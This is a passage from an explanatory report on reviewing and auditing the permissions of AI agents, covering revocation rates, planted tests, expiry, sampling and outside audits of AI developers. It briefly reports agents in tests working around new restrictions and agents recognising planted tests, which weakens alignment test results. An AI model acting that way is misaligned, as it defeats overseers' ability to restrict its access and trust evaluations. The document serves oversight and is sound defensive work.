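Groll and co-authors also looked for wrong "keep" decisions. For each reviewer, they trained a model to predict that person's decisions from details such as the employee's job and the type of permission. The other reviewers' models then voted on each decision. The first models approved almost everything because nearly all their training decisions were "keep". An AI system trained on a company's past reviews could easily copy the reviewers' leniency too.

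The researchers then gave more weight to models whose reviewers had decided similar cases. In a test on 36,181 decisions for one application, the improved version flagged 33 "keep" decisions, and the company's experts confirmed 30 were wrong. The researchers had chosen a strict setting to keep the list short, so there may have been many more errors.

Four of the flagged decisions concerned two employees who had left the company the month before. Their manager knew this and marked their other permissions for removal, but a system administrator who did not know kept the remaining four. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

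### Where the number of excess permissions settles

A review that removes only a small share of the excess can still stop its growth, but only once the excess is large. Let S be the number of excess permissions just before a review, r the share of them that the review removes, and g the number of new ones that arrive before the next review. Then

S(next) = S × (1 − r) + g

The number settles when each review removes as many as arrive, so r × S = g and S = g/r.

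Suppose a company's agents gain 10 excess permissions a quarter, starting from none.

| Share of the excess removed per quarterly review | Level at which the excess settles | Reviews needed to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 184 | About 12 |
| 20% | 50 | About 3 |
| 50% | 20 | 1 |

If each quarterly review removes 5.4% of the excess access, as that company's reviewers did, the excess levels off at about 18 quarters' worth of growth. It takes three years to get halfway to that level and keeps rising even though every review takes place on time. At the wholesaler, a head of finance who removed excess access at the same rate would have had about a 5% chance of removing the right to delete files in June.

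This calculation combines an expert estimate with data from one company that may not have been typical. If only 10% of the company's permissions were excess, the reviewers removed up to 12% of the excess, and the level is 8 quarters' worth of growth. If 3% were excess, they removed up to 41% of it, and the level is about 2.4 quarters' worth. A low revocation rate can therefore result from either a nearly useless review or a fairly good one.

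The formula also assumes that every excess permission has the same chance of removal at each review. But a reviewer who does not recognize a permission as excess in March will probably not recognize it in June either. If reviewers never recognize one in five of the new excess permissions, those permissions will accumulate at two a quarter without limit.

Thoroughness matters as much as frequency. One yearly review that removes 20% of the excess leads to the same level as quarterly reviews that remove 5% each, which is 200 in this example. According to Baumer and colleagues, some organizations review every quarter when the rules require only a yearly review, because they worry that too few managers will take part in any one review. More frequent reviews may also tire the managers, which would lower r. Automatic expiry lowers g instead, since it removes permissions without a reviewer.

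### An experiment with default answers

Reviewers might remove more access if the software suggested removals. To test this, Baumer and colleagues asked 102 people, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to review permissions in a fictitious marketing department. Each person judged 160 permissions, half of them excess. A one-page description of the teams and their tasks contained enough information to judge every permission correctly.

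The software preselected "keep" for one group of 34, "remove" for another, and nothing for the third. Participants could change any answer. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published averages.

| Preselected answer | Permissions revoked | Of the 80 excess ones | Of the 80 needed ones | Accuracy score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 60 | 8 | 91.9% | 26 |
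| Keep | 66.1 | 59 | 7 | 92.3% | 19 |
| Remove | 77.2 | 64 | 13 | 89.4% | 21 |

The accuracy score is the average of the share of needed permissions that employees have after the review and the share of unneeded ones that they lack. It started at 87.2%, so these scores represent smaller gains than they seem to.

Preselecting "remove" led to about ten more revocations than preselecting nothing, but roughly half of the extra revocations removed permissions that employees needed. The groups showed statistically significant differences in the number of revocations but not in accuracy. One participant in the "remove" group accepted the default for all 160 permissions, which accounts for some of the mistaken revocations.

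Better suggestions would help only a little. The researchers regrouped the decisions to simulate software that preselected the right answer every time. Even then, reviewers would have kept about 16 of the 80 excess permissions and revoked 7 of the needed ones. Suggestions based on which permissions an agent has recently used would contain errors, so they would probably help less.

Across all three groups, participants removed about 76% of the excess, compared with at most 5.4% at Groll's company if it was typical. They had clear information, no colleagues who might complain, and so many excess permissions that they could expect to find some. The experiment shows that people can do this work under good conditions, but it does not establish whether managers will do it in real reviews. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the study.

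### Why reviewers keep access

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people who carry out access reviews and identified five difficulties: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Ten years later, the experts in Baumer and colleagues' study described much the same problems.

Scale is probably only part of the explanation. The reviewers at Groll's company had 84 permissions each on average, which would take less than 12 minutes to review at the students' pace of about eight seconds per decision. Some reviewers had only one or a few decisions to make, so others had many more than the average. But most reviewers probably lacked knowledge or motivation more than time.

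Like the administrators who seldom tighten limits, a reviewer has more to lose from revoking a permission than from keeping it. A wrong revocation can be traced to one reviewer, whereas all the earlier reviewers share the blame for a wrong approval. Some people also prefer to leave things as they are, which psychologists call *status-quo bias*. In the experiment, where nobody would suffer from a revocation, participants who were shown no preselected answer still kept 57.8% of the permissions when 50% would have been correct. Baumer and colleagues suggest status-quo bias as a possible reason but did not test it.

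Some of these causes change when the account belongs to an agent.

| Cause | With an employee | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A large company may have hundreds of thousands of permissions to review | Teams can create agents quickly, but one decision can cover many identical agents |
| Unclear names | The manager knows the job but not what the permission does | The names are no clearer, though a written purpose can define the job |
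| Blame | A colleague cannot work and may take the revocation personally | Nobody takes it personally, but the work stops and the department complains |
| Status-quo bias | Keeping access feels like the safe choice | The same |
| Exceptional cases | People cover for colleagues on leave or need access for training | Jobs may be seasonal or needed only for recovery |
| Departures and job changes | Personnel records show them | Someone has to record that the agent's task has ended |

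The last difference may matter most. Schira (2018) argues in *Rethinking User Access Certifications* that reviews find little to correct at companies where the personnel system automatically removes access when someone leaves or changes jobs, and are more useful where people handle these changes by hand. An agent never resigns or changes departments, so unless its company has built an equivalent process, a review may be the first time anyone checks whether it still needs its access.

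A company can reduce the fear of blame by making revocations easy to reverse the same day. Someone should still watch the agent's log for the first few days, in case it tries to work around the new restriction, as agents in Anthropic's tests did.

Choosing the reviewer is harder because the owner, who knows the agent's work best, also has an interest in looser limits, as with resetting a baseline. For permissions to make payments or delete files, a second reviewer from outside the department is worth the extra time.

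Reviewers also need useful information. Groll describes related research in which two organizations added data from other systems, such as usage statistics and personnel records, to their reviews. Reviewers then revoked significantly more permissions, although this does not show that the extra revocations were right. A clearer screen seems to save time more than it prevents mistakes. Jaferian and colleagues tested a new design with 340 people, who worked more efficiently in five of seven tasks but were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

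Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions can fail altogether. One expert in Baumer and colleagues' study required a note for each permission, and a reviewer filled every field with question marks.

### Measuring whether a review worked

Schira recommends two basic figures, the share of permissions that a review removes and the share of accounts that lose at least one. If five accounts have five permissions each and reviewers remove two from the same account, the review has removed 8% of the permissions, and 20% of the accounts have lost at least one.

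It is more useful to know both how many accounts lost access and how much each one lost. If many accounts lose one permission each, the company is probably granting that permission too widely, perhaps through a shared role. If a few accounts lose nearly all their permissions, the company is probably failing to shut down accounts after people leave. For agents, the second pattern would suggest that some kept their access after their projects ended.

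Schira also suggests reviewing less often if reviews lead to few or minor changes, but acknowledges that a low removal rate can mean either good controls or tired reviewers. If the reviewers are tired, reviewing less often lets more excess permissions build up. In the earlier example, moving from quarterly to yearly reviews at 5.4% would raise the level of excess permissions from 184 to about 735. A company should therefore review less often only after someone else has checked a sample of the "keep" decisions. It should also report undecided permissions separately, so that nobody mistakes them for revocations.

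Time per decision can identify the worst reviews. In the experiment, time and accuracy were not correlated overall, but the six people who reviewed all 160 permissions in six minutes or less (at most 2.25 seconds each) averaged 77.1% accuracy, below the 87.2% they would have scored by changing nothing. It therefore makes sense to flag very fast reviews, but not to set a target for longer ones.

Blanket approvals, where a reviewer keeps everything, need a similar threshold. At Groll's company, reviewers removed 1.3% of the permissions they decided on. If those removals were random, about a third of reviewers with 84 permissions would remove none, so an alarm would flag many of them needlessly. With 300 permissions, the chance of removing none falls to about 2%, and a reviewer who keeps them all is worth checking. Baumer and colleagues recommend asking another person to check suspicious reviews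 instead of discarding them, because keeping everything is sometimes correct.

They also suggest asking reviewers how well they think they did. In the experiment, people's own ratings matched their accuracy fairly well (a correlation of about 0.6). Managers may be less frank than students, since admitting to a careless review could get them into trouble.

None of these figures shows whether anyone carried out the revocations. CIS has companies compare their inventory with the accounts that exist and count those that should have been disabled or removed. An agent's owner can do the same with permissions by taking a new snapshot a week after the review and trying a few of the revoked actions. This catches permissions the agent still has through another role or settings file. If administrators carry out only nine in ten revocations, a review meant to remove 5.4% of the excess removes 4.9%, and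 the excess settles at about 20 quarters' worth of growth instead of 18.

The owner should repeat the comparison after three months and count how many revoked permissions have come back. If someone restored a permission because a job failed, the reviewer was probably wrong to revoke it. If a permission came back without a request in the change record, an automatic process may be granting it, and the next reviewer will have to remove it again.

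## Choosing between continuous checks, random samples, planted tests and outside audits

Periodic reviews can leave much of the excess access in place, so a company needs other ways to find it or keep it from building up. The main options differ in what they find, how quickly they find it, and who could undermine them.

| Method | What it finds | How soon | Main cost | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
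| Continuous check | Changes that break a written rule | Within minutes or a day | Setup and false alarms | Anyone who can edit the rule or mute the alert |
| Automatic expiry | Nothing, but it ends access on a set date | On that date | Jobs that stop when access ends | Anyone who can renew access or choose a distant date |
| Random sample | Common problems that take human judgment to recognize | At the next sample | Reviewers' time | Whoever draws the sample |
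| Planted test | Reviewers and guardrails that no longer stop bad requests | After about 20 items | Preparing harmless items | Anyone who picks easy items or warns the reviewers |
| Outside audit | Problems that insiders have come to accept | Up to a year later | Fees and staff time | Anyone who limits the auditor's access or edits the findings |

The wholesaler would have needed several of these checks. An alert on approval settings would have reported the June change the same day, and an expiry date would have ended the April exception in May. A person checking the agent's riskiest permissions at the end of June could have asked why the agent could still delete files. Planted tests could have shown whether the clerk still caught bad entries.

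### Continuous checks

Software can check any rule that requires no judgment. It can report an expired exception, a new wildcard, a payment setting that no longer requires approval, or a setting that differs from the change record. Cumulative-sum charts can also detect slow trends. But if a permission complies with every rule, software cannot determine whether the agent's work still requires it.

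A continuous check can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier connected with chemical and biological risks.

A company can look for such gaps by regularly attempting something the guardrail should block. Once a week, for example, a script could use the invoice agent's account to try to delete a file in a test folder. If the deletion succeeds, the guardrail has failed. The company should also test its alerts by making a harmless forbidden change and checking that the right person hears about it. These tests find gaps only in the cases they cover, so the script should vary the action.

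### Automatic expiry

Expiry limits the number of exceptions even if nobody ever looks for them. Suppose managers grant g new exceptions a month, each lasts L months, and people renew a share q of them whenever they expire. The average exception then lasts L / (1 − q) months, and the number in force settles at

g × L / (1 − q)

With 10 new exceptions a month and a three-month term, the results are:

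| Share renewed at each expiry | Average life of an exception | Exceptions in force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 30 |
| 50% | 6 months | 60 |
| 80% | 15 months | 150 |
| 95% | 5 years | 600 |

If people renew every exception, the number of exceptions grows without limit. Routine renewal is hard to notice because each exception still has a valid date and a recent approval. A manager who finds 40 exceptions expiring on a busy day will be tempted to click "renew all".

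The company can remove that button, require a current reason for each renewal, and have someone other than the requester approve it. It can also cap renewals. With a limit of two, no exception lasts longer than nine months, so no more than 90 can be in force at once. If the work still requires an exception after nine months, the company should decide whether to change the rule. People can get around the cap by requesting the same exception again as a new one, but the company would see this in the count of repeats.

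Putting an expiry date on everything would make routine renewal worse. If 200 agents hold 2,000 permissions and all of them expire every quarter, someone has to make 8,000 decisions a year, most of them obvious renewals. Expiry dates work better for exceptions and for permissions that could allow serious damage. Owners should get a warning two weeks before expiry, and permissions needed for disaster recovery should be on a separate list so that they do not lapse unnoticed.

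### Random samples

With a sample, a reviewer can examine a few permissions closely instead of glancing at thousands. Let p be the share of permissions that are excess, s the chance that the reviewer recognizes an excess permission, and n the number of permissions in the sample. Each item leads to a finding with probability p × s, so the chance of finding at least one excess permission is

1 − (1 − ps)^n

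If 5% of the permissions are excess, the chances are:

| Sample size | If the reviewer recognizes half | If the reviewer recognizes all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78% | 95% |
| 120 | 95% | 99.8% |

A reviewer who recognizes only half of the excess permissions therefore needs about twice the sample.

Finding one excess permission shows that a problem exists but gives little information about its size. Suppose a reviewer who recognizes half of excess permissions finds 3 in a sample of 120. The best estimate is that 5% of all permissions are excess, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Quarterly samples of this size could not detect a rise from 5% to 7%. Tracking the trend requires the monthly counts, and the samples help check whether those counts classify permissions correctly.

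The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If 40 agents share one role, 40 lines in the sample may come from a single decision, so the company should list each shared role only once.

A random sample will probably miss a rare danger. If one permission among 2,000 is dangerous, a sample of 120 has a 6% chance of including it. A reviewer who recognizes half of the dangerous permissions they see therefore has a 3% chance of finding it. Drawing a new sample each quarter raises that chance to only about 11% over a year.

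Sampling by risk improves this without adding work. Suppose 80 of the 2,000 permissions allow an agent to pay money, delete data or change someone's access. The reviewer can check all 80 and pick the other 40 items at random from the remaining 1,920. If the dangerous permission is among the 80, the chance of finding it rises from 3% to 50%. A second reviewer who judges independently would raise it to 75%. Coverage of the rest is weaker, because 40 random items have only a 64% chance of revealing any ordinary excess.

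This works only if the permissions are sorted correctly. If someone puts the dangerous one in the larger group by mistake, the chance of finding it falls to about 1%. The right to edit supplier records may look harmless to someone who does not know that small payments go out without approval, so whoever does the sorting should consider each agent's permissions and exceptions together.

Someone outside the owner's department should draw the sample from a protected snapshot after the quarter has ended. Otherwise the owner could choose the items or tidy up only the ones due for inspection.

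### Planted tests

The sampling formula depends on s, the share of excess permissions that reviewers recognize. Most companies have never measured s, but they can do so with *planted tests*, in which someone inserts a harmless item with a known correct answer and records whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers worked this way.

At the wholesaler, a tester could create a fictitious supplier and submit a request to change its bank account, attaching a letter that does not match the new account number. If the clerk approves the request, no money can move because the accounting system blocks all payments to that supplier. To test an access review, the tester could give an agent read access to an empty folder unrelated to its work, then see whether the owner removes the access.

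A few precautions keep the tests from disrupting work:

- The tester writes down the correct answer beforehand and asks a colleague to confirm that it is clear.
- A technical block makes the item harmless even if every reviewer approves it.
- The reviewer learns that it was a test right after deciding, before phoning a bank or starting an investigation.
- Each planted permission has an expiry date, or it will become an excess permission itself.
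- Staff know that the company runs such tests but not when.

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted items, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. For a sample of 120 with 5% excess, the chance of a finding is then between 89% and 99%, so a rough catch rate may be good enough for estimating that chance. It is less useful for following a trend, because a fall from 12 to 8 catches between two quarters could easily be chance. Over a year, 48 catches out of 80 would narrow the interval to about 48% to 71%.

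Airports have long used planted tests on security screeners. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. A company can run similar tests during normal work, but the screeners' catch rates do not apply to someone comparing an invoice with a letter.

Planting many items can also make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss more when there is little to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Twenty planted requests spread among 2,000 real ones over a quarter would therefore give a more realistic result than twenty in one afternoon.

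The difficulty of the items matters just as much. A tester who wants a good result can plant obvious errors, so the items should resemble real past mistakes, and someone outside the reviewers' department should choose them.

A company can also send planted items, such as forged supplier letters, to the agent. These results need more caution because the agent may recognize that it is being tested. It could reject 20 planted letters and still accept one from a real fraudster. In a March review of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw a risk that awareness of being tested had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. It is more reliable to test whether the payment system would block a fraudulent transfer that the agent had approved, since that result does not depend on the agent's behavior.

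### Outside audits of AI companies

People who approved each small change may no longer notice the combined effect, and they often benefit from it. Outside auditors can take a fresh look, but they depend on the company for access. Recent assessments of AI developers show how much the terms of that access matter.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

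The outside reviewers' judgment of the monitoring is the finding most relevant to audits elsewhere. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it made no redactions.

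Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data and details of model architecture as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

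Auditors given more access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe how they depended on the missing evidence.

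OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the tasks OpenAI set out for these organizations. Some of the assessors also published their own terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
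| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), with a test of its monitors planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

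In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff involved, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

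Limits on auditors' access to staff and their messages also matter. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. This restriction would matter a lot to an auditor looking for erosion, because the person who knows why a check disappeared may be a junior employee who is not on the list.

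These arrangements are voluntary, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

These audits deal with AI developers, mostly with the risk of catastrophe, and none covers the month-by-month loosening of limits at ordinary customers. The closest is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. But its assessment window was one month, too short to show a slow trend. The wholesaler could buy a model that had passed all these assessments and still let it pay invoices without approval.

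A customer's audit should be easier in one respect than an audit of an AI company, because it can test simpler claims. To check that "no agent can pay more than €500 without approval", an auditor can inspect the settings and attempt a larger payment without approval. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders could check.

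### What the auditor needs

An auditor needs the raw change record because a summary can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the finance department gives an auditor a one-page year-end summary listing 12 exceptions, all approved and none past expiry. The change record might show that managers had renewed nine of them every month and had rewritten a rule so that 30 other cases no longer counted as exceptions.

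The auditor also needs the frozen baseline from January, because a later one would hide the wholesaler's five changes.

A team that benefits from looser limits should not control the record or the baseline, since it could leave an awkward change out of the record or hide it by resetting the baseline. Someone outside the agents' departments should run the protected store and give the auditor direct read access.

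To find unrecorded changes, the auditor should also take new snapshots of perhaps ten agents directly from the live systems. The auditor should choose the agents and the people to interview.

The AI developers' agreements offer some useful contract terms. The auditor should be free to list any requests the company refused and to say whether missing evidence affected the conclusions, and the full report should go to someone above the agents' owners. Anthropic did not have to pay METR, but most companies will have to pay their auditors. The board or another body outside the audited departments should hire them, so that an auditor does not lose next year's contract for criticizing a department it audits.

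### A schedule for 200 agents

Suppose an organization has 200 agents with the 2,000 permissions described above, including 80 high-risk ones. The schedule below combines the methods. A *rollback* restores the last stricter setting that someone approved.

| When | What the organization checks | What triggers a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Expiry dates, unrecorded changes, new wildcards and lost approval steps; once a week, actions that guardrails should block | An expired exception, an unrecorded loosening, or a forbidden action that succeeds |
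| Monthly | A snapshot of every agent against the frozen baseline; charts of exceptions and excess permissions | A chart signal that nobody can explain within ten working days |
| Quarterly | All 80 high-risk permissions and a random 40 of the others; 20 planted requests | A high-risk permission that no current task needs, or 12 or fewer planted requests caught |
| Yearly | An outside audit and the total change since the original baseline | Any loosening that senior management does not explicitly accept |

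Before an agent starts work, someone outside its department should also compare its first baseline with its written purpose to find any missing limits.

Software that runs continuous checks can restore the old setting when an exception expires or a change has no entry in the record. If a forbidden action succeeds, there may be no working setting to restore, so the agent should lose the permission it used until someone repairs the guardrail.

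When a monthly check produces a chart signal, the reviewer should reverse any setting that has been loosened since the estimated start of the rise and has no current reason to stay loose. The investigation has a ten-day limit so that the looser settings don't stay in place indefinitely.

The threshold of 12 is meant for an organization that relies on its reviewers to catch 80% of bad requests. If they do catch 80%, there is about a 3% chance that they will catch 12 or fewer of the 20 bad requests in a quarterly check and trigger a rollback. If their true catch rate has fallen to 50%, the chance of a rollback is about 87%.

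A poor result also casts doubt on earlier decisions that relied on the same reviewers. The organization should reverse any loosening from the past year, such as the wholesaler's June change, that was justified mainly by a long run of approvals. Sending those requests back to the same tired reviewers would achieve little, so other people should review them, or the agent should stop that work until the catch rate recovers.

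Once a year, management should see all the changes to limits on one page, beside the auditor's findings, and decide whether the combined change is acceptable. If management does not accept a change, the old limit returns, even if the change caused no trouble during the year.

The cost depends on local conditions, but we can roughly compare this schedule with a full review by assuming that staff time costs €60 an hour and an outside auditor charges €1,200 a day.

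| Work | Time per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two alarms a week, half an hour each | 52 hours | €3,120 |
| Monthly comparisons, one day each | 96 hours | €5,760 |
| Quarterly samples of 120, ten minutes per permission | 80 hours | €4,800 |
| Twenty planted tests a quarter, one hour each | 80 hours | €4,800 |
| Outside audit | 15 days | €18,000 |
| Total | | €36,480 |

A single full review of all 200 agents would cost €60,000 at the €300 per agent assumed earlier. This estimate excludes the cost of initial setup and of work interrupted by rollbacks. The audit accounts for half of the €60,000, and a small company could limit it to the agents that can move money or delete data.

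Owners will sometimes have good reasons to delay a rollback, such as needing to finish the annual accounts. They should be able to ask for a delay, but someone outside their department should decide, and the delay should have an expiry date. The same rules should apply to postponing a check. If the March sample is moved to May, the change record should show who approved the postponement and when it ends.
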